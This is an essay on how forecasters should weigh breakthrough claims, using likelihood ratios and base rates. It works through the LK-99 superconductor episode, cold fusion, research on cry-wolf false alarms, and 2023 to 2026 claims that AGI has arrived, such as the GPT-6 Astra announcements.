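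A null result, meaning a test that finds no effect, depends on whether the laboratory made the right material. If m is the probability that it did, and d is the probability that it would then detect a real effect,

probability of a null result if the claim is true = 1 − m × d

With m at 50 percent and d at 80 percent, a true claim still produces a null result 60 percent of the time. If a false claim produces one 90 percent of the time, a null result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2/3, which hardly changes them. If X-rays confirm that the laboratory made the right compound, m rises to nearly 100 percent and the null result multiplies the odds by about 2/9.

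This uncertainty applied to LK-99. *On the synthesis methodologies to prepare Pb9Cu(PO4)6O* (2023) reports that most of the modified recipes tested did not produce the compound. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023) attributes the wide range of results to uneven samples and the lack of a precise recipe. Kumar and colleagues judged their first sample as good as the original, although it contained more copper sulfide. Their null result therefore deserved more weight than one from an unchecked sample.

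A controlled replication reduces these doubts. The laboratory confirms its sample's composition, tests its instruments on a known superconductor and compares samples with and without the suspected impurity. Several null results of this quality might be 18 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true.

An alternative explanation cancels earlier evidence. Copper sulfide behaves the same way whether or not LK-99 superconducts. But once Habamahoro and colleagues had traced the reported electrical and magnetic anomalies to copper sulfide impurities, those anomalies were no longer much more likely if LK-99 superconducted than if it didn't. If the explanation covers all the anomalies, the forecaster returns to roughly the odds from before they were reported. Going well below those odds requires evidence against the claim itself, such as a pure sample that shows no effect.

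### A superconductor claim that starts at 2 percent

Suppose a start-up announces a room-temperature superconductor, and one in 50 comparable claims has proved true. The starting odds that the claim is true are therefore 1 to 49. The ratios below and the probabilities behind them are illustrative.

| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Illustrative ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
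| Base rate | | | | 2% |
| Press conference before a paper | 30% | 60% | 1/2 | 1.0% |
| No heat-capacity measurement | 40% | 80% | 1/2 | 0.5% |
| Video of partial levitation | 60% | 20% | 3 | 1.5% |
| Favourable calculation | 80% | 40% | 2 | 3.0% |
| An outside laboratory reports the same drop in resistance | 40% | 10% | 4 | 10.9% |
| Another laboratory finds nothing in a doubtful sample | 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 7.5% |
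| Several laboratories find nothing in pure samples | 5% | 90% | 1/18 | 0.45% |
| An impurity explains the levitation and the drop in resistance | 5% | 60% | 1/12 | 0.04% |

The last ratio cancels the 3 for the video and the 4 for the outside report.

The probability peaks at about 11 percent, far below the 45 percent or so that bettors paid for LK-99. A price of 45 percent corresponds to odds of 9 to 11. To get there from 1 to 49, a forecaster would need

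(9/11) ÷ (1/49) ≈ 40

so the combined evidence would have to be about 40 times likelier if the claim were true. The three favourable items in the table multiply to only 24. Even someone who ignored the press conference and the missing measurement would stop at 33 percent.

Different starting points change the result a great deal in the early weeks:

| Starting probability | Ratio needed to reach 45% | Peak, with the same illustrative ratios | After all the evidence |
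|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 163 | 2.9% | 0.01% |
| 2% | 40 | 10.9% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 7.4 | 40% | 0.2% |

Someone who started at 10 percent could nearly have justified the LK-99 price. But that starting point assumes one in ten such claims is true, which is hard to reconcile with the record of room-temperature superconductor claims. By the end, the starting point hardly matters, because all three forecasters give the claim a probability far below 1 percent.

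### Common errors in the arithmetic

Counting dependent confirmations as independent overstates the evidence. If five positive reports were independent and had a likelihood ratio of 4 each, they would multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability in the example from 2 percent to 95 percent. But suppose a false claim has a 10 percent chance of containing a shared flaw, such as an impurity produced by the recipe, that makes every laboratory as likely to report success as if the claim were true. The combined ratio then cannot exceed 10, however many laboratories agree, because the flaw would produce the same reports as a true claim. The five reports would raise the probability to only 17 percent.

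*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that agreement can become evidence against a conclusion. It models a police line-up in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. The model includes a 1 percent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90 percent of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from an even chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. Witnesses at an unbiased line-up would usually disagree, so a long unanimous run suggests bias. Perfect agreement between laboratories making a difficult material should raise a similar suspicion.

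Press coverage is usually weak evidence for a dramatic claim, because newspapers cover such claims whether or not they are true, and most of the articles draw on the same few sources. A forecaster who gives each of 50 articles a likelihood ratio of 1.1 multiplies the odds by 117, which raises the probability in the example from 2 percent to about 70 percent. The correct ratio for all 50 together is close to 1 unless a reporter has found something new. Astral Codex Ten accused LK-99 bettors of a similar mistake.

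**Positive reports appear first**, so news of one confirmation is weaker evidence than a positive result from a laboratory chosen in advance. Suppose 20 laboratories test a material, and each has a 20 percent chance of a quick positive result if the claim is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. A positive result from a laboratory chosen in advance has a likelihood ratio of 4. But the chance that at least one of the 20 reports success is 99 percent if the claim is true and 64 percent if it is false, so the news that "a laboratory has confirmed it" has a ratio of only about 1.5. Using 1.5 in the worked example would lower the peak from 11 percent to about 4.5 percent.

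If the forecaster learns that all 20 laboratories have finished and only one succeeded, the evidence instead counts against the claim. The chance of exactly one success is 6 percent if the claim is true and 38 percent if it is false. Knowing how many laboratories have tried is therefore more useful than reading the one positive report closely.

**Giving null results full weight when the recipe is vague.** If there is an even chance that the published recipe omits an essential step, ten failed replications can at most halve the odds that the claim is true, because all ten laboratories could fail even if the original material is a superconductor. Applying a ratio of 2/9 to each failure separately would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. A test of the announcers' own sample by one laboratory could be more informative than all ten failures.

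### Should forecasters dismiss extraordinary claims?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim that starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes more likely than not only if the evidence is more than 999 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Some people go further and dismiss such claims almost automatically. This takes little effort and is usually right, since a forecaster who rejects every claim from a class with a 2 percent base rate will be wrong only about one time in 50.

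People who investigate a claim also risk being persuaded by a one-sided case. David Hume, the 18th-century philosopher who argued that testimony could hardly ever establish a miracle, wrote in a letter that he had never known anyone deliberate about nonsense "who did not believe it before the end of his inquiries" (reproduced in John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure*, 2000). Hume was exaggerating, but an amateur who spends a week reading enthusiasts' posts about a superconductor may well finish with a less accurate estimate than the base rate.

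The main objection to this policy is that it also rejects true claims. Hume himself gave the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe that water could freeze, and considered the refusal reasonable. A forecaster who dismissed every surprising claim would have rejected the Wright brothers' flights and the Soviet fusion results from the T-3. Earman adds that nobody should assign a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. He doubts reports of alien abduction but does not give them zero probability. Abductees tell similar stories, but he attributes the similarity to television and other media, so he does not count the reports as independent. Physical evidence, such as pieces of a flying saucer, would change his mind.

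Deming (2016) argues in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that people misuse Sagan's saying against ideas that are merely new. He would reserve "extraordinary" for claims that a massive body of evidence directly contradicts. By that standard, cold fusion was extraordinary and LK-99 was not, since no accepted theory ruled it out. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't make LK-99 probable, because a claim that contradicts no accepted theory can still belong to a class in which almost every announcement is false.

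Mark Xu points out in *strong evidence is common* that perhaps one person in a million has his name, yet strangers believe him when he introduces himself. If they would then accept odds of 20 to 1 that his driving licence shows the same name, his statement has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Very strong evidence can therefore be ordinary, and a low starting probability is no reason to stop looking for it.

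A lottery example in Peter Millican's *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025) explains most of why a stranger's word can establish a name with a prior probability of one in a million, but not a superconductor with a prior probability of one in 50. In the example, a lottery has 10,000 tickets, and a newspaper prints the correct winning number 99 percent of the time. If it prints 4,137, a reader should be 99 percent confident in that number, even though its initial chance of winning was one in 10,000. The newspaper's mistakes are spread across all the other numbers, so it would hardly ever print 4,137 in particular by mistake.

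Millican's improved version of Hume's rule compares the probability of an event with the probability of a false report of that event. A false name or misprinted lottery number can take many forms, so a false report of any particular one is unlikely. Mistakes in superconductor research, however, tend to produce the same claim. A bad electrical contact, a magnetic impurity or a faulty calibration can each lead a hopeful team to announce a room-temperature superconductor. The rule therefore supports strong initial doubt about such announcements, but it does not justify refusing to look at better evidence.

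A sensible compromise is to dismiss the claim by default but decide in advance what evidence would reopen the question. For a superconductor, that could be zero resistance and a Meissner effect in the same sample, measured by two unconnected laboratories. A forecaster using this rule would have accepted Bednorz and Müller's discovery a few months late, but would have avoided most of the work on false claims. The rule suits materials that many laboratories can make, but a similar rule would have kept a forecaster doubting the Wright brothers for more than four years.

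### Acting on a small probability

The value of a breakthrough does not make a claim to have achieved it more or less likely to be true. *Extraordinary claims*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, says that important consequences and costly policy implications don't make a claim extraordinary. They do affect what people should do at a given probability.

In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) use this point to criticize the rapid dismissal of cold fusion. They argue that the more that could be lost by wrongly rejecting a claim, the less evidence a field should need to stay open to investigating it, a principle they call "Big Bang, Low Bar". They quote the physicist Edward Teller, who told a workshop in October 1989 that cold fusion's low probability "has to be balanced against the great novelty". Teller wanted the research to continue for the sake of pure science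 and thought it premature to discuss applications.

Messinger and colleagues also describe a drawback of shutting a field out. They quote the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in 1994 that cold fusion papers almost never appeared in refereed journals and that researchers inside the field avoided criticizing one another. This makes later positive results harder to interpret, because fewer critics have looked for mistakes. Some of the three work in the field and have an interest in keeping it open, but their argument supports cheap, well-designed tests even for someone who thinks cold fusion is almost certainly false.

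Suppose three people agree that the superconductor in the worked example has a 3 percent chance of being real:

- A laboratory director can test it for $20,000. The test has a 40 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and an early confirmation would be worth $10 million to the laboratory. The expected benefit is 0.03 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $120,000, so the test is worth running.
- A trader sees shares in "yes" at 45 cents. They are worth about 3 cents if the resolver makes no mistakes, so the trader should bet on no.
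- A cable manufacturer could switch to the new material at once, gaining $100 million if it works and losing $50 million if it doesn't. The expected loss is about $45 million, so the manufacturer should wait.

A huge prize doesn't justify unlimited spending. A 0.01 percent chance of a trillion-dollar discovery has an expected value of $100 million. If the next experiment has only a 1 percent chance of detecting the effect even if it is real, that experiment is worth at most $1 million.

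## Revising an arrival-date forecast after a false announcement

Once a forecaster has a probability that a claim is true, it can go into the forecast of when the technology will arrive. Either the technology already exists, or it doesn't and the old forecast stands. While nobody knows which, the forecast should be a mixture of the two. If c is the probability that the claim is true,

chance of arrival by a date = c + (1 − c) × old chance

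Someone who gave room-temperature superconductivity a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and gives a new claim a 10 percent chance of being true, should raise the forecast to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5 percent. If the claim fails, its probability drops to zero and the forecast returns to slightly under 5 percent, because some of the time before 2030 has passed.

The mixture puts a spike of probability at today's date, in case the claim is true, and shrinks the rest of the forecast in proportion. It doesn't move the whole forecast a few years earlier, because if the claim is false, the technology is no closer than it was before the announcement.

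The spike can move a forecast's median disproportionately. In Metaculus' *When will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved?* (2023), 67 forecasters had a median of November 2051 and put a quarter of their probability before September 2035. A new claim with a 10 percent chance of being true would move that median to the date by which the old forecast reached 44 percent, or roughly 2048 if the probability between 2035 and 2051 is spread evenly. At the 45 percent that bettors gave LK-99, the median would move to the old forecast's 9 percent date, which is before 2035. When the claim failed, the median would jump back more than 16 years, although the long-run prospects had hardly changed. The probability of arrival by a fixed date is a better measure here because it rises only in proportion to the claim's chance of being true.

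### A real market on superconductivity before 2030

A market's resolution criteria can reduce the spike in its price after an announcement. Manifold's *Will room-temperature and -pressure superconductivity be achieved before 2030?* uses Metaculus's criteria, which require a material to superconduct at some temperature between −5 and 105 °C and at about normal pressure. A credible replication must also be published in a peer-reviewed journal before 2030, so the question could still resolve to no after a true announcement in late 2029. If a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and a true claim has an even chance of a published replication in time, the claim should add a little under 5 points to the price instead of 9.5.

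The Manifold market stood at 18 percent in December 2024, a year after the Korean committee's final report on LK-99. It was at 15 percent in April 2025, 18 percent again in October, and 8 percent by November. LK-99 can't explain these movements, because hardly anyone still thought it might be a room-temperature superconductor.

During the ten-point fall in autumn 2025, the number of traders rose from 49 to 50 and the total staked from about 22,000 to 24,000 units of play money. A claim with a 10 percent chance of being true should cause a rise smaller than that fall. In a market this small, a forecaster could easily mistake the effect of a few bets for the effect of an announcement.

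### What a failed claim changes for good

A failed claim can still have lasting effects. It can reduce trust in similar announcements, close off a technical route, or change how much work people put into the field.

A false announcement lowers the starting probability for the next similar claim. In the broad class of superconductor claims used earlier, one of 23 had succeeded before LK-99, and one of 24 had afterwards. By Laplace's formula, that lowers the starting probability for the next claim from 8.0 to 7.7 percent. The drop should be much larger for a new claim from the same people. But the arrival date depends on what materials can do and who is looking for them, not on whether earlier announcers were credible. Lowering the arrival forecast as well because "these people are always wrong" usually counts the same failure twice.

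**The loss of a technical route** does lower the arrival forecast, by an amount that depends on how much the forecaster had expected from that route. Suppose the technology is possible and arrives at a constant rate of 5 percent a year. The chance that it arrives within ten years is

1 − e^(−0.05 × 10) ≈ 39 percent

A 5 percent chance in each of ten separate years would give a total of 40 percent, which differs slightly because this formula applies the rate continuously. If the failed route accounted for a tenth of the yearly chance, ruling it out lowers the rate to 4.5 percent and the ten-year chance to 36 percent.

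LK-99's failure should have barely changed a sensible forecast for room-temperature superconductivity. Before July 2023, hardly anyone expected the first room-temperature superconductor to be a lead phosphate containing copper, so even a tenth of the forecast's probability would have been far too much to assign to that route. The right share is the one the route had before the announcement. A forecaster who estimates it afterwards, when the material has been in the news for weeks, will probably set it too high.

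A failed claim does not always rule out the approach behind it. ZETA and the Soviet T-3 both held their hot gas in a ring, so anyone who gave up on ring-shaped machines after ZETA's failed claim would also have given up on the T-3's design, which worked.

**Changes in effort** can make the forecast date earlier or later. In the table, the arrival rate is proportional to the amount of work, which probably overstates the effect because the extra laboratories often try the same things.

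| After the failed claim | Arrival rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5% a year | 39% |
| A route with a tenth of the rate closes | 4.5% | 36% |
| A route with half of the rate closes | 2.5% | 22% |
| A fifth of the researchers leave for good | 4% | 33% |
| Effort rises by a fifth for two years, then returns to normal | 6%, then 5% | 41% |

A lasting stigma matters much more than a brief rush of interest. Cold fusion acquired such a stigma, and large funders returned to it only decades later, with modest sums. But the stigma mostly damaged cold fusion itself. It was no reason to stop building conventional fusion machines, so it should have had little effect on a forecast of when those machines would produce power.

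The 5 percent rate is only an illustration, and bettors have been less hopeful about superconductors. Prices listed with Manifold's *Will we get room temperature superconductors before 2032?* were 6 percent for before 2026, 14 percent for before 2030 and 17 percent for before 2032. From 2026 onwards, those prices imply a chance of roughly 2 percent a year. At that rate, ruling out a route that accounted for a tenth of the yearly chance lowers the ten-year probability from 18 to about 16.5 percent.

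### The probability of never

The calculations so far assume that the technology is possible. Suppose the forecaster also gives a 20 percent chance that it never arrives. The ten-year chance is then 0.8 × 39, or about 31 percent. If ten years pass without it, the probability of never becomes

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−0.5)) ≈ 29 percent

This rise comes from waiting alone, because a technology that will never arrive was certain to be absent after ten years, while one that can arrive had a 61 percent chance of still being absent. The probability that the technology will never arrive is 40 percent after 20 years and passes 50 percent after about 28. The calculation does not include the number of people who falsely announced the technology in the meantime.

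A false announcement further raises the probability that the technology will never arrive only if such announcements are more common when the technology is impossible than when it is merely late. If the chance of a false announcement within ten years were 75 percent for an impossible technology and 50 percent for a late one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and a false announcement would raise the probability that the technology will never arrive from 29 to 38 percent.

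There is little reason to expect a difference that large. Faulty contacts and magnetic impurities mislead people in both possible and impossible worlds, and after ten years without success, people in both have been searching for equally long. False announcements could even be more common in possible worlds, because real progress attracts people who then make mistakes. Reports of unidentified superconducting objects multiplied after Bednorz and Müller's genuine discovery. If false announcements had a 60 percent chance in impossible worlds and 75 percent in possible ones, seeing one would lower the probability that the breakthrough never arrives from 29 to 25 percent. Without a specific reason to favour either direction, the likelihood ratio should stay close to 1.

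How much waiting changes a forecast depends heavily on the shape of the original forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gave the example of someone who is 99 percent sure that an event will happen, and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. One day without the event barely changes the forecast. But after 990 such days, the probability that it will ever happen falls to about 50 percent, because the original forecast gave a 1 percent chance that it would never happen and about a 1 percent chance that it would happen in the last 10 days.

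Meanwhile, the chance that it happens on the next day has risen from about 0.1 percent to 5 percent, because the remaining probability is concentrated in ten days. With a constant yearly rate, as in the earlier example, the chance of arrival in the coming year falls only from 3.9 to 3.5 percent over the ten years of waiting. Unlike a forecaster who expected a steady 2 percent a year, one who was confident of arrival "by 2030" should therefore be ready to sharply raise the probability that it never arrives as 2030 approaches.

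Published forecasts usually give only an upper limit on the probability that a breakthrough never arrives. The Metaculus forecasters whose median arrival date was November 2051 put 23.3 percent of their probability beyond 2080, so the probability they gave to it never arriving was at most 23.3 percent.

### Whether repeated false alarms discredit the expectation

Many people draw the stronger conclusion that an expectation deserves no belief if enthusiasts have said for decades that the breakthrough is here or about to happen and have been wrong every time. This argument has some force, because we should have less confidence in a forecast that rests on the judgement of people who keep being wrong.

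Scott Alexander argued against the general form of this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argues that the safe doses did not prove the doctor wrong, because the doctor had said only that each dose might be harmful.

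He gives a numerical example about the war in Ukraine. Under one theory, each new type of Western weapon has a 2 percent chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Under a rival theory, the chance is zero. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, and then sees three new types arrive without a nuclear strike, should lower the probability of the first theory only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

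Alexander admits he made the opposite mistake. Joe Biden's critics called him senile in 2020 and again in 2022, and good public performances seemed to refute them, so Alexander dismissed the same charge in 2024. He estimates that a man of Biden's age has about a 4 percent chance of developing dementia each year, or about 8 percent over the two years when Alexander had stopped paying attention. He thinks critics of AI safety rules make the same mistake when they cite earlier, smaller models that proved harmless.

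Alexander's argument concerns cautious warnings. A false announcement is a much bolder claim, and his own rule treats the two differently. He describes someone who predicts at every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Listeners should lose trust in her slowly if she gives a 2 percent chance each time, and fast if she gives 98 percent. In one of his examples, a listener settles on 45 percent as a compromise between a friend's 90 percent and his own near-zero estimate. After three uneventful elections, he should be down to 0.09 percent. People who announce that a technology exists are in effect claiming something close to 100 percent, so they should lose most of their credibility after one clear failure, while a forecaster who had said 2 percent a year should lose almost none.

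Commenters found a gap in the argument. One asked when someone who wrongly believes something is inevitable should give up. Another objected that some examples assume what is in dispute, since people who doubt that Russia would ever escalate don't accept that a threshold exists.

Alexander replied by comparing the hypothesis that Fidel Castro has a normal human lifespan with the hypothesis that he is immortal. Castro's survival to 110 should barely change the balance, because immortality starts with a tiny probability and a few people do live that long. His survival to 150 would change it a great deal. This is the same calculation as updating the probability that a breakthrough will never arrive, except that actuarial tables supply the dates. No such table exists for a new drug or technology, so forecasters have to write down a distribution of arrival dates before the waiting starts, or they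 can always say "not yet".

The reply suits some technologies better than others. Alexander relies on a risk that rises with dose or age until the outcome is nearly certain, and he says that a fixed chance per election should be treated differently. There may be no material that superconducts at room temperature and normal pressure, so a forecaster should assign a meaningful probability to one never being found. That probability should grow over time, but the increase should depend on how much time has passed and the state of the research, not on the number of false announcements.

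Forecasters who rely on other people's judgement can make the same calculation. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to enthusiasts who expect a 10 percent chance each year and sceptics who expect 1 percent, for an average of 5.5 percent. The chance of ten years passing without an arrival is 35 percent if the enthusiasts are right and 90 percent if the sceptics are. After ten such years, the enthusiasts' weight therefore falls from 50 to 28 percent, and the yearly chance falls from 5.5 to 3.5 percent.

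It also matters who is making the prediction. A commenter on the same post pointed out that one person repeating a prediction three times is a bad sign for it. If one person makes the prediction, then two, then ten, the event may be getting closer. But the growing number is evidence only if the newcomers reached their view independently, and few of the people who became excited about LK-99 did.

### What false alarms do to people's behaviour

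Research on disaster warnings shows how people respond to repeated false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should do more harm where false alarms are more common.

Simmons and Sutter looked for that pattern in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent, with other factors held constant. The study supports the cry-wolf explanation only indirectly, because it did not observe how people responded to warnings.

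Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, completed 804 telephone interviews within weeks of 17 warnings or tornadoes between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. By the study's estimate, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any such action. Yet respondents' own impressions of how often alarms were false did not predict what they did. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false.

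The result is only suggestive. Just 11 percent of the sampled households took part, and counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways. It is also odd that people's behaviour would track a ratio they could not report.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect in four online surveys of about 4,160 people in 12 southeastern states. The actual false-alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict whether that person reported taking action in a past tornado. On average, respondents guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false, about half the national figure. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. After a false alarm, 58 percent said they would be more inclined to listen to the next warning, though such answers are weak evidence of future behaviour.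 The telephone study asked about more recent events, which is a reason to favour its account of what people did, but it does not resolve the disagreement. A review passage in *Socio-meteorology* (2021) calls the existence of the cry-wolf effect debatable.

Phone data from Ukraine don't rely on people's memories. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly after alerts in the first months, but by summer they responded much less. The researchers found that neither a switch to basements or inner rooms nor learning that local alerts were unreliable explained the decline, which was steepest where people had spent longest under alert. They attribute it to fatigue, and estimate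 that a sustained response could have prevented a further 8 to 15 percent of the civilian casualties in the later months.

People can therefore stop reacting without having learned anything about how accurate the alarms are. The size of these effects does not carry over to breakthrough announcements, because people decide whether to believe those, not whether to run to a shelter. But a forecaster who dismisses the tenth superconductor claim may also be tired of such claims rather than well calibrated. Comparing the dismissal with a base rate the forecaster wrote down beforehand can help tell the two apart.

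*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which some loss of trust is reasonable. A person who receives an evacuation order updates their beliefs in response to the authority's action, then decides whether to leave. The model supports announcing drills in advance, so that people do not mistake them for failed warnings. Scientists can similarly label a result as provisional, as Bednorz and Müller did.

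Stating a probability may also help. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people trusted and followed winter-weather warnings more when these included a probability (*How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance*, Insurance Journal, 2015). *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that compliance suffers most when people read volcano alerts as yes-or-no predictions. A forecaster who publishes "14.5 percent by 2030, of which 9.5 points depend on this claim" can later remove those points without appearing to abandon the whole forecast.

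## Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

Laboratories had to make LK-99 before they could test it, and the Korean committee never received the original samples. An AI system is much easier to test, because its maker usually sells access to it within days of the announcement. But people still disagree about what AGI means, so a forecaster has to find out what each announcer meant by it.

### Claims from 2023 to August 2026

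| Date | Who made the claim | System | What counted as AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford | Language models of the time | Doing things nobody had directly trained them to do |
| April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, an economist | OpenAI's o3 | His own impression of its intelligence |
| August 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by implication | GPT-5 | No fixed test |
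| January 2026 | Robin Sloan, a novelist | Language models in general | Generality, as opposed to training for one purpose |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia | AI agents | Building a company worth $1 billion |
| 4 August 2026 | Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who said it may have happened | Recent models | No fixed test |
| 26 August 2026 | Huang | AI systems, "for many tasks" | No fixed test |

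The 2023 argument is the most carefully reasoned of these. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate, so a pocket calculator counts as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models count as general even though they were barely articulate. A model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word, and users can then ask it for an open-ended range of things.

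One objection is that language and reasoning are separate in people, since someone who loses the use of words after brain damage may still be able to play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation. His definition is coherent, but it makes AGI a much smaller event than most forecasters have in mind, because it includes the models of 2023, which could not do a day's office work. Sloan's argument, which Willison (2026) quotes, is similar and has the same consequence.

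The claims about o3 and GPT-5 relied more on impressions. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, at a very expensive setting. François Chollet, who created the test, said he did not think o3 was AGI. When the model was released four months later, Cowen said it was AGI and asked readers how much smarter they had expected AGI to be.

GPT-5 is a weaker case. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI companies, wrote in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025) that Altman had implied the model could be tantamount to AGI. A forecaster should hesitate to count an implication as an announcement. Jeremy Kahn reported that GPT-5 scored about 57 percent on a framework that compares AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult.

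Huang's March claim used an odd definition of AGI. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved. An AI could meet that standard by creating a single popular app, so it hardly tests whether a system is general. TechSpot reports that Huang did not think AI could run Nvidia.

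In August he told investors that the industry had not agreed on what intelligence was, and then said it had achieved AGI for many tasks. He cited an Nvidia system that had scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) explains that the system was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with extra software around it. The software gave the model a lasting memory and a supervisor that intervened when it got stuck repeating itself. Nvidia raised the score from 30 percent to 100 percent without changing the model. Chollet objected that the score covered only the public demonstration games, not the benchmark itself.

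### The September 2026 statements

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he added that readers should decide for themselves whether the model qualified as AGI. He had once expected a single big moment, he said, but AGI had come in pieces (Fortune, 2026).

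Brockman was more guarded in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, than in his personal announcement to reporters. He told Stratechery "we're into the AGI era now", but then predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold", which is a claim about other people's opinions. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's most intelligent and listed its benchmark scores, but did not declare it AGI.

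Three days later Huang dropped the qualifications. "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team," he wrote on X (reproduced in Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived'*). He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra, who had called the data centre's home town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang did not define AGI, but he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February.

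These interests make the post weak evidence, though they don't make the claim false. Suppose Huang would have written it 80 percent of the time if Astra were AGI, and 60 percent of the time if it were merely the best model yet. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.3. Investors seem to have judged the post similarly, since *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) set out to explain why the stock market did not react. Brockman also had something to gain, because OpenAI was planning to go public (The Next Web, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*).

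Altman had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory could control or monitor its models well enough to keep scaling them up at full speed for much longer. Huang's claim and Pachocki's warning are compatible, but OpenAI's leaders did not present a common position.

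### The replies

Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) made the same complaint about Huang and Brockman. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, wrote that the evidence was still lacking.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. These objections are at least partly testable. But Walsh's standard is strict, because a system could outperform people at nearly everything and still fail at something a child finds easy.

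Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the concept of AGI instead. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because in her view no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But her argument better supports the conclusion that nobody can tell whether Astra is AGI than the conclusion that it isn't.

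OpenAI's later statements have not settled the matter. In November a clip of Altman at a conference spread online as an announcement that AGI had arrived. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) reports that the clip took his words out of context. Asked whether OpenAI's models could now improve themselves, he answered that, as with AGI, nobody could draw a clear line between having it and not having it. He then said the company "absolutely" did not have AI that designed its successors without human supervision. On 2 December Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported his forecast that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe.

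### Outperforming people at most paid work

A forecaster can test an AGI claim much as physicists tested cold fusion, by choosing a definition, listing what must be true if the system meets it, and looking for a measurement of each item. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If Astra meets this definition, it should, without help, beat human professionals more than half the time on a fair sample of paid jobs.

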